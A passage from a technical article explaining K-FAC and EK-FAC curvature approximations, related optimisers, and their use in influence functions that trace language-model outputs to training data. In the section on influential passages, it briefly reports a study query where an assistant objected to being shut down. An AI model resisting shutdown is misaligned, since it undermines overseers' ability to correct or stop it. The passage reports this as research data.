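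| Input 1 to output 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

K-FAC assigns the highest curvature to the weight from input 1 to output 2, whose gradient is always zero. It does so because input 1 and the derivative for output 2 are both large on average, though never in the same case. K-FAC's Frobenius error is √(1 + 16 + 0.0625 + 1) = 4.25. EK-FAC is exact here because F is diagonal in this basis. In general, QᵀFQ has nonzero off-diagonal entries, and EK-FAC omits all of them.

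George and colleagues point out that a smaller error in approximating F does not guarantee a better update, because the update uses the inverse. Suppose that in some basis F has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and the gradient is (1, 1). The exact natural gradient is then (1, 1)/1.9. The diagonal matrix with the smallest Frobenius error, about 1.27, has entries of 1. It gives the update (1, 1), which is 1.9 times the correct length. A diagonal matrix with entries of 1.9 has a larger error, 1.8, but gives exactly the right update for this gradient.

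### Training with EK-FAC

EK-FAC also reduces the error from stale curvature estimates. Computing eigenvectors takes a lot of time, so George and colleagues did it only every 50 to 500 updates. Re-estimating s takes little time, so they did it with every batch. In one test, they computed a layer's eigenvectors only once, at the start of training. K-FAC's eigenvalues soon drifted away from those of the exact matrix, while EK-FAC's stayed much closer.

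On an eight-layer autoencoder for handwritten digits, EK-FAC lowered the training loss faster per epoch than K-FAC, SGD or Adam. In wall-clock time it only matched K-FAC, although a version with a running average of s was faster. The validation loss was the same as with K-FAC.

For CIFAR-10, George and colleagues used the factors that ignore spatial correlations, which take less computation. On ResNet-34, EK-FAC with the running average outperformed K-FAC and SGD per epoch and in wall-clock time. On VGG11, it did better per epoch, but K-FAC with smaller batches matched it in wall-clock time. All the K-FAC and EK-FAC runs used the empirical Fisher and networks without batch normalisation.

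NIPS published the EK-FAC paper in 2018, but one reviewer saw no gain in the submitted draft's figures over well-tuned SGD with momentum and batch normalisation, despite about twice the computation. The paper gives better evidence that EK-FAC improves on K-FAC than that either is worth using instead of SGD.

It is also unclear how much of K-FAC's benefit comes from approximating the Fisher matrix F well. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* mentions two other explanations. Methods like K-FAC may mainly adapt to gradient noise, or K-FAC with its usual damping may work because it resembles gradient descent on neuron outputs instead of weights. If either is right, approximating F more accurately may not speed up training.

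### The expand and reduce rules

Transformers, the networks behind language models, also share weights, since they apply the same matrices to every token. Applying K-FAC to them therefore involves the same sum over positions as in a convolution layer. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, by Runa Eschenhagen and colleagues, distinguishes two ways to handle this sum.

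The "expand" rule treats each position as a separate example, and computes A from the individual aₜ and S from the individual gₜ. Apart from scaling, this is KFC. The "reduce" rule first averages the activations over the R positions and adds up the derivatives:

Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ ≈ (Σₜ gₜ)(Σₜ aₜ / R)ᵀ.

It then computes A from the averaged activations and S from the summed derivatives.

Either the reduce rule or KFC can be closer to the true squared gradient. In a case with one weight, one example and two positions, if both activations and both derivatives are 1, the gradient is 2 and its square is 4. The reduce rule gives 1² × 2² = 4, while KFC gives 2 × 1 = 2. If the activation and the derivative at the second position are both −1 instead, the squared gradient is still 4 and KFC still gives 2, but the reduce rule gives 0 because the two activations cancel, as do the two derivatives.

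For deep linear networks with squared loss, the expand rule is exact when the loss has a separate term for each position, as it does for each token in translation. The reduce rule is exact with average pooling and a single loss term per image, where KFC is not. In transformers, attention mixes information between tokens, so even the expand rule is not exact.

The reduce rule is cheaper. In a test with a wide residual network and batches of 1,024, an update took 0.63 seconds, against 1.36 with the expand rule, which ran out of memory at 2,048. On a small GPT-2 model, computing the factors took 70% as long. Eschenhagen and colleagues also timed both rules against tuned first-order optimisers, which use only gradients, on two training tasks:

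| Task | First-order optimiser | Expand | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network on molecules, updates | 31,887 | 16,106 | 15,566 |
| Graph network on molecules, hours | 2.33 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet, updates | 122,139 | 87,464 | 92,550 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet, hours | 26.1 | 19.6 | 20.3 |

The two rules performed about equally well, and both saved roughly a quarter to a half of the time. K-FAC ran on a shortened learning-rate schedule with some extra tuning. None of the first-order optimisers' runs reached the target when they also had a shortened schedule and extra tuning. But Eschenhagen and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to show that K-FAC is the better algorithm.

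The choice of rule mattered more for setting weight decay automatically from the curvature. The reduce rule halved the running time, but the resulting networks assigned lower probabilities to the test labels.

### The optimisers of 2025 and 2026

Developers of large models usually use AdamW rather than K-FAC. AdamW is a diagonal method that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient and applies weight decay separately. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond the Matrix Sign*, call AdamW the de facto standard and describe Muon as a strong competitor for pretraining language models. Muon needs no curvature matrix. It treats the averaged gradient of a layer as a matrix and makes all its singular values equal, so that the update is equally strong in every direction the matrix contains.

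Shampoo is closer to K-FAC. For a layer with gradient matrix G, it accumulates GGᵀ and GᵀG, then multiplies G on the left by an inverse root of the first sum and on the right by an inverse root of the second. Unlike K-FAC, it needs only the gradient, so it doesn't require a new formula for each type of layer. Nagwekar (2025) recounts in *Towards Guided Descent* that Shampoo reached the target performance fastest in AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms.

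SOAP, which Nagwekar describes as "Adam" in Shampoo's rotated space, closely resembles EK-FAC. Both methods rotate the gradient into the eigenvectors of a Kronecker product, rescale each coordinate by a second moment measured in that basis, and rotate back. They also refresh the second moments more often than the eigenvectors. SOAP differs in taking its eigenvectors from Shampoo's matrices instead of A and S, and in dividing by the square root of the second moment, as Adam does. In 2018, George and colleagues suggested running Adam in K-FAC's eigenbasis as future work.

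Variants of Muon have also used K-FAC's factors. Zhang and colleagues' method chooses each update by minimising a quadratic model of the loss whose curvature comes from A and S. It multiplies by the factors without inverting them. In pretraining GPT models, it reached the same validation loss as Muon in up to 8.49% less time.

### Why few people train with K-FAC

K-FAC's matrix inversions add computation, but researchers have found ways to limit how much they slow training. Ba and colleagues ran them on idle CPUs. Eschenhagen and colleagues refreshed the factors only every 10 or 50 updates, and in the molecule experiment, loading the data took longer than K-FAC's extra work.

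K-FAC's memory use is harder to reduce. A transformer layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, and AdamW stores 134 million extra numbers for them. K-FAC's two factors have 285 million entries, and their inverses have another 285 million. Eschenhagen and colleagues acknowledge that the memory can be prohibitive even with the reduce rule, and that inversion can become unstable in the low-precision arithmetic common in large training runs. They suggest sparse factors and inverse-free methods as remedies.

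K-FAC also adds settings to tune, most importantly the damping. Ma and colleagues found it about as sensitive to its settings as SGD. Osawa and colleagues (2018) defended K-FAC by arguing that many practitioners had spent years optimising the settings for SGD but had little experience with K-FAC. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the early results, but it does not reduce the tuning a new user has to do.

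Finally, K-FAC is easy to implement incorrectly. A program has to intercept activations and derivatives inside each layer, and a missing scale factor in the loss changes the curvature without raising an error. Dangel and colleagues report that the details of existing packages are often undocumented, and that some of the team had been unable to test their own code fully. Their tutorial provides a step-by-step recipe and tests for cases where K-FAC should be exact.

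K-FAC is better established in neural-network quantum physics, where a network takes the positions of particles and returns the value of their wavefunction, and training lowers the estimated energy. Li, Ong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Attention is all you need to solve chiral superconductivity*, and their network found a superconducting state without any built-in assumption that particles pair up. K-FAC was first used in this field in 2020, when DeepMind trained FermiNet, a network for molecules, with it. Physicists were already using a form of the natural gradient called "stochastic reconfiguration", and K-FAC made it practical for larger networks.

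Researchers also use K-FAC's curvature estimates outside optimisation, to measure a network's uncertainty, remove unneeded weights, merge models and trace outputs to training data. For a finished model, they can compute the factors once instead of refreshing them throughout training.

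## 2023 to 2026: influence functions for large language models

A model's weights stop changing once training ends, so an estimate of its curvature stays up to date. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to trace the outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters back to passages in their training data. The largest models previously analysed this way had 300 million parameters. EK-FAC made the larger scale possible by approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix with little computation.

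### The influence formula

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. Retraining the model with an extra copy of the example would measure this change directly, but doing so for every passage in a training set would take too much computation. The influence function is instead calculated at the model's final weights, without retraining.

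Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss, and let H be the Hessian there. Adding one example's loss, multiplied by a small number ε, adds εr to the gradient, where r is the gradient of that example's loss. The minimum moves by Δθ to the point where the new gradient is zero, HΔθ + εr = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹r.

Now take a query, which is a prompt together with a completion, and let q be the gradient of the completion's negative log-probability. Moving the weights by Δθ raises the log-probability by −qᵀΔθ = εqᵀH⁻¹r. For neural networks, researchers replace H with the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, which gives

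influence = qᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹r.

A positive score means that more weight on the example makes the completion more likely.

Multiplying by the inverse curvature can reverse the ranking of two examples. With curvatures of 100 and 1, no damping and q = (1, 1), examples with gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1) have plain dot products with q of 10 and 1, but influences of 0.1 and 1. The first example has the larger gradient, but it lies in a high-curvature direction, where a small change in the weights is enough to offset it.

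### Why the inverse was the bottleneck

Each query needs one inverse-Hessian-vector product, or IHVP: the vector (G + λI)⁻¹q. Its dot product with each training gradient then gives the scores. Koh and Liang, who brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, computed the IHVP with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. It starts from x = q and repeats

x ← q + x − α(G + λI)x,

estimating G from a new batch of data at each step. When x stops changing, αx is the IHVP.

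LiSSA is a form of gradient descent, so it also makes slow progress in directions of low curvature. On real networks it often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start over for each query.

With EK-FAC, each query requires only a rotation into the eigenbasis, a division by the damped eigenvalues and a rotation back. Computing the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, but it is done once per model and the result is reused for every query. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that accuracy also matters more here than in training. An optimiser can often make more progress in the same computing time by taking more steps with a cruder inverse, but an error in the IHVP directly distorts the influence scores.

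### Sums over tokens

A language model uses the same weights at every token, so its gradient for a passage is a sum over tokens. KFC relied on assumptions about images to handle the corresponding sum over positions. Grosse and colleagues were unsure whether such assumptions were justified for transformers.

A wrong assumption can change the curvature by a large factor. Suppose each of T tokens contributes a gradient component with mean zero and second moment m along one direction in weight space. The sum of these contributions has second moment Tm if they are independent and T²m if they are identical. For the 512-token passages in the study, these are 512m and 262,144m.

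A single scaling factor probably wouldn't fix this, because the correlation between tokens is likely to differ by direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles might be largely independent from token to token, while those related to a passage's topic would stay correlated over long stretches. Treating tokens as independent would then understate the curvature in topic-related directions and overstate the influence of passages that share a topic.

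Their solution has two steps. They first compute A and S as if every token were a separate example, and find the eigenvectors. Then they measure the eigenvalues using the gradient of the whole passage:

sᵢ = E[(QᵀDθ)ᵢ²], with Dθ = Σₜ aₜ ⊗ gₜ and Q = U_A ⊗ U_S.

(Their printed formula omits the transpose on Q, which is needed to rotate into the eigenvectors and appears in the original formula by George and colleagues.) The labels still come from the model's predictions. The program feeds in the real text and samples a next token at each position, but doesn't feed the sampled tokens back in.

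As in a convolution layer, this corrects the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. If correlations between tokens link two of these directions, EK-FAC still omits that link.

### Memory and training gradients

Grosse and colleagues calculated influence only through the MLP layers, the fully connected layers that process each token separately, and treated the attention weights as fixed. This probably misses some influence, but the MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there.

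For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores two eigenvector matrices with M² and P² entries and one eigenvalue for each of the MP weights. Relative to the weights, the extra memory is

M/P + P/M + 1,

which is 5.25 when P = 4M, a common shape for these layers. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs needs 352 million extra numbers for its 67 million weights. For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues split each factor into two blocks, which halved the memory for the factors. In a test on a smaller model, this changed the influence scores only slightly.

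Once the inverse was tractable, computing the training gradients became the main bottleneck. Computing them for the whole training set would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat this for every query. Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword filter, which selected the 10,000 passages with the most distinctive words in common with the query. This filter misses passages that are related to the query in meaning but not in wording.

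Alternatively, they processed many queries together, so that they had to compute each training gradient only once. To fit the queries in memory, they replaced each layer's IHVP with a rank-32 matrix. For the layer above, this takes about 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, and the error in the scores was negligible. They could then scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages, still only a fraction of the training set.

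### Testing EK-FAC's influence estimates

Retraining a large language model without one passage was too expensive to use as a test of influence functions. It would also have been a poor test, because the formula's derivation assumes that training reaches a unique minimum. Large networks have many minima, and training usually stops before reaching one.

Grosse and colleagues therefore tested their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Juhan Bae and others had proposed in 2022. It gives the weights θ that minimise

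average D(new outputs, old outputs) + ε × (loss on the example) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the final weights from training. D is the Bregman divergence of the loss, a measure of how far the outputs have moved. For a softmax classifier with cross-entropy loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The PBRF thus describes how the weights change if the model fits one example a little better while its other outputs and its weights stay close to where they were. For small ε, the change in the weights is exactly −ε(G + λI)⁻¹r, whether or not training had converged.

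The small-scale tests used two regression datasets, two sets of 28 × 28 greyscale images and CIFAR-10. For each of ten test points, Grosse and colleagues estimated the influence of 500 training examples and compared the estimates with a PBRF optimised to convergence. They also tested five queries on a language model with 810 million parameters, where they could only approximate the PBRF, by running many optimisation steps. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's, and both did better than the plain dot product of gradients. Over ten queries, EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, even counting the time to fit it.

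Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, give more detailed timings for a tiny language model with about 1.6 million analysed weights. They used the conjugate-gradient algorithm as the reference and scored 500 training examples for each query:

| Method | Rank correlation with reference | One-off time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
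| Conjugate gradient | reference | none | 15 minutes |
| LiSSA | 0.52 | none | 75 minutes |
| Gradient dot product | 0.22 | none | 6 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 70 minutes | 4 seconds |

EK-FAC takes less compute than conjugate gradient from the fifth query onward. Restricting it to MLP layers lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.52, so attention weights matter, though less than one might expect from their 25% share of the analysed weights.

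Both comparisons test whether EK-FAC calculates the influence formula accurately. They don't test whether the formula predicts the effect of retraining, a question Grosse and colleagues explicitly left open.

### Which passages were influential

The four models in the study had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Many of the queries were replies from an assistant built by Anthropic, including one in which it objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages for this reply shared phrases such as "continue existing" but were otherwise largely unrelated to it. For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene with the spaceship computer Hal, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

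Other queries showed the same trend. For a word problem about selling clips, one of the most influential passages for the smallest model was about a legal dispute over elevator clips, while the most influential passages for the largest model contained worked mathematics. In the smallest model, English passages had almost no influence on Korean and Turkish translations of two queries, but their influence grew with model size.

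Grosse and colleagues removed passages whose influence was concentrated in a handful of tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, and it was unclear whether they were errors or real influences. The filter probably doesn't explain the trend, since it applied to all model sizes, but it makes the lists look more coherent than unfiltered lists would.

Influence was concentrated, but no single passage dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages had 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that an extra copy of the passage would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. No passage reached that score for any of the eight queries plotted for the largest model, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues found the exact text of famous quotations in their scans, but no other clear case of the assistant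 copying a training passage.

The most surprising result was that influence depended on word order. Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and scored invented training sentences against it. Reworded versions stayed influential as long as Pfaff's name came last. When his name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence had no further effect. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone.

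They suggest that a transformer uses its lower layers to represent the preceding words and its upper layers to form predictions, so learning a fact in one word order doesn't update the weights needed for the other. But this result is about influence scores, and full training might still generalise across word orders. G treats the outputs as a linear function of the weights, so it can't capture learning that requires several layers to change together.

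The study also covered only pretrained models, all smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's replies. Its results are about how such replies became possible during pretraining, not why the fine-tuned assistant produced them.

### Evidence of failure on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In one test, the training data mixed harmless instructions with 20 harmful ones, and the task was to trace a harmful reply to a harmful example. For Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful in the following percentages of cases:

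| Share of harmful data | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| 25% | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 8% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |

DataInf is a fast approximation designed for LoRA. Representation similarity ignores gradients and simply compares the model's internal activations on the two texts.

This is a reasonable test, because the harmful examples clearly caused the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with about 90% after training on the mixture. Another test by Li and colleagues is less direct. A method scores well if its top examples come from the same category as the query, such as the same type of arithmetic problem, although examples from other categories may also have influenced the answer.

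Li and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the IHVP, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning and, most fundamentally, the use of weight changes to measure behaviour. The first explanation may account for much of the failure. They did not test EK-FAC. LiSSA scored almost exactly the same as the plain dot product in every task on Mistral, which suggests that its approximate inverse had very little effect. LiSSA starts from the dot product if its first vector is the query gradient, and Wang and colleagues show that stopping it after J steps is like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping.

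### Retraining tests and a more accurate inverse

Wang and colleagues tested whether a better IHVP improves predictions of what happens after retraining. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer x and improves it with repeated steps,

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(G + λI)x − q],

where P is EK-FAC's approximation of G and a new batch supplies G at each step. The bracket measures the remaining error using the real curvature, and EK-FAC rescales the correction so that shallow directions don't lag behind. ASTRA usually converged in under 200 steps, and the same step size worked in all the reported comparisons with LiSSA.

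They scored each method by retraining models on 100 random halves of the training set. For each half, they summed the influence scores of its examples to predict the outcome for a query. They then measured the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes across the halves. This takes a lot of computation. The experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

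ASTRA reached a correlation of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues attribute EK-FAC's weak result there to the extra assumptions it inherits from KFC. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues, but this evidently wasn't enough to make up for eigenvectors based on those assumptions.

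These results counter the claim that influence functions are unreliable in general, but they don't settle the dispute over large language models. The only language model tested was GPT-2, and predicting the effect of removing half the data is a different task from finding a few harmful examples.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning causes a further problem, because the query depends on the fine-tuned weights while the training passage affected the pretrained ones. Bao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. A change in the pretrained weights then carries over to the fine-tuned model, and the influence formula contains two inverses:

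qᵀ(G_ft + λ_ft I)⁻¹(G_pt + λ_pt I)⁻¹r.

Here q and G_ft come from the fine-tuned model, and r and G_pt from the pretrained one. EK-FAC approximates both inverses. In the two pairs of models checked, fine-tuning changed the weights by at most 8% of their overall size.

Bao and colleagues tested the formula on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking it factual questions and searching for sentences that stated the answers. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage formula outperformed keyword search, the ordinary influence formula and representation similarity (the best method in Li and colleagues' tests), though even the best results were far from perfect. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the formula was little better than a dot product.

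The top passage can be hard to interpret. For example, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article that the method ranked as most influential was on the right topic, but it correctly traced a similar cookie to Japan, so it was not a source for the wrong answer.

### Storing gradients in one bit per coordinate

Researchers who want to ask new questions over time could save the training gradients instead of recomputing them, but one gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) use EK-FAC to compress the gradients in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

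Their method, EOGP, rotates each layer's gradient into EK-FAC's eigenvectors and keeps the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, dividing each by √(sᵢ + λ). It then uses correlations among these coordinates, which EK-FAC ignores, to choose a smaller set of directions. It stores only the sign of each remaining coordinate, plus one number per layer for their average size. Queries go through the same steps but keep full precision.

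For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces a gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB. A store for 10 million examples would take 1.2 terabytes instead of 624 petabytes, and building it would take about 29 days on one GPU. The shared projection matrices add roughly 1 GB for each of about 450 weight matrices, for a total of about seven uncompressed gradients' worth of space.

In retraining tests on GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per example predicted the outcomes better than competing compression methods with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC, which needs 162 MB. Earlier work had suggested worse results. Grosse and colleagues doubted that low-dimensional projections would work, because the inverse makes most directions about equally important. Wang and colleagues found that discarding low-curvature directions, which EOGP drops first, made influence estimates worse on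 two image datasets.

Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion parameters required too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely EOGP reproduced EK-FAC's rankings on them. On GPT-2, the compressed versions that agreed more with EK-FAC also tended to predict the results of retraining better, with a rank correlation of 0.95 when comparing the top 20 examples. This supports using EK-FAC as a reference for compression, but it doesn't rule out errors in EK-FAC itself on the larger models.
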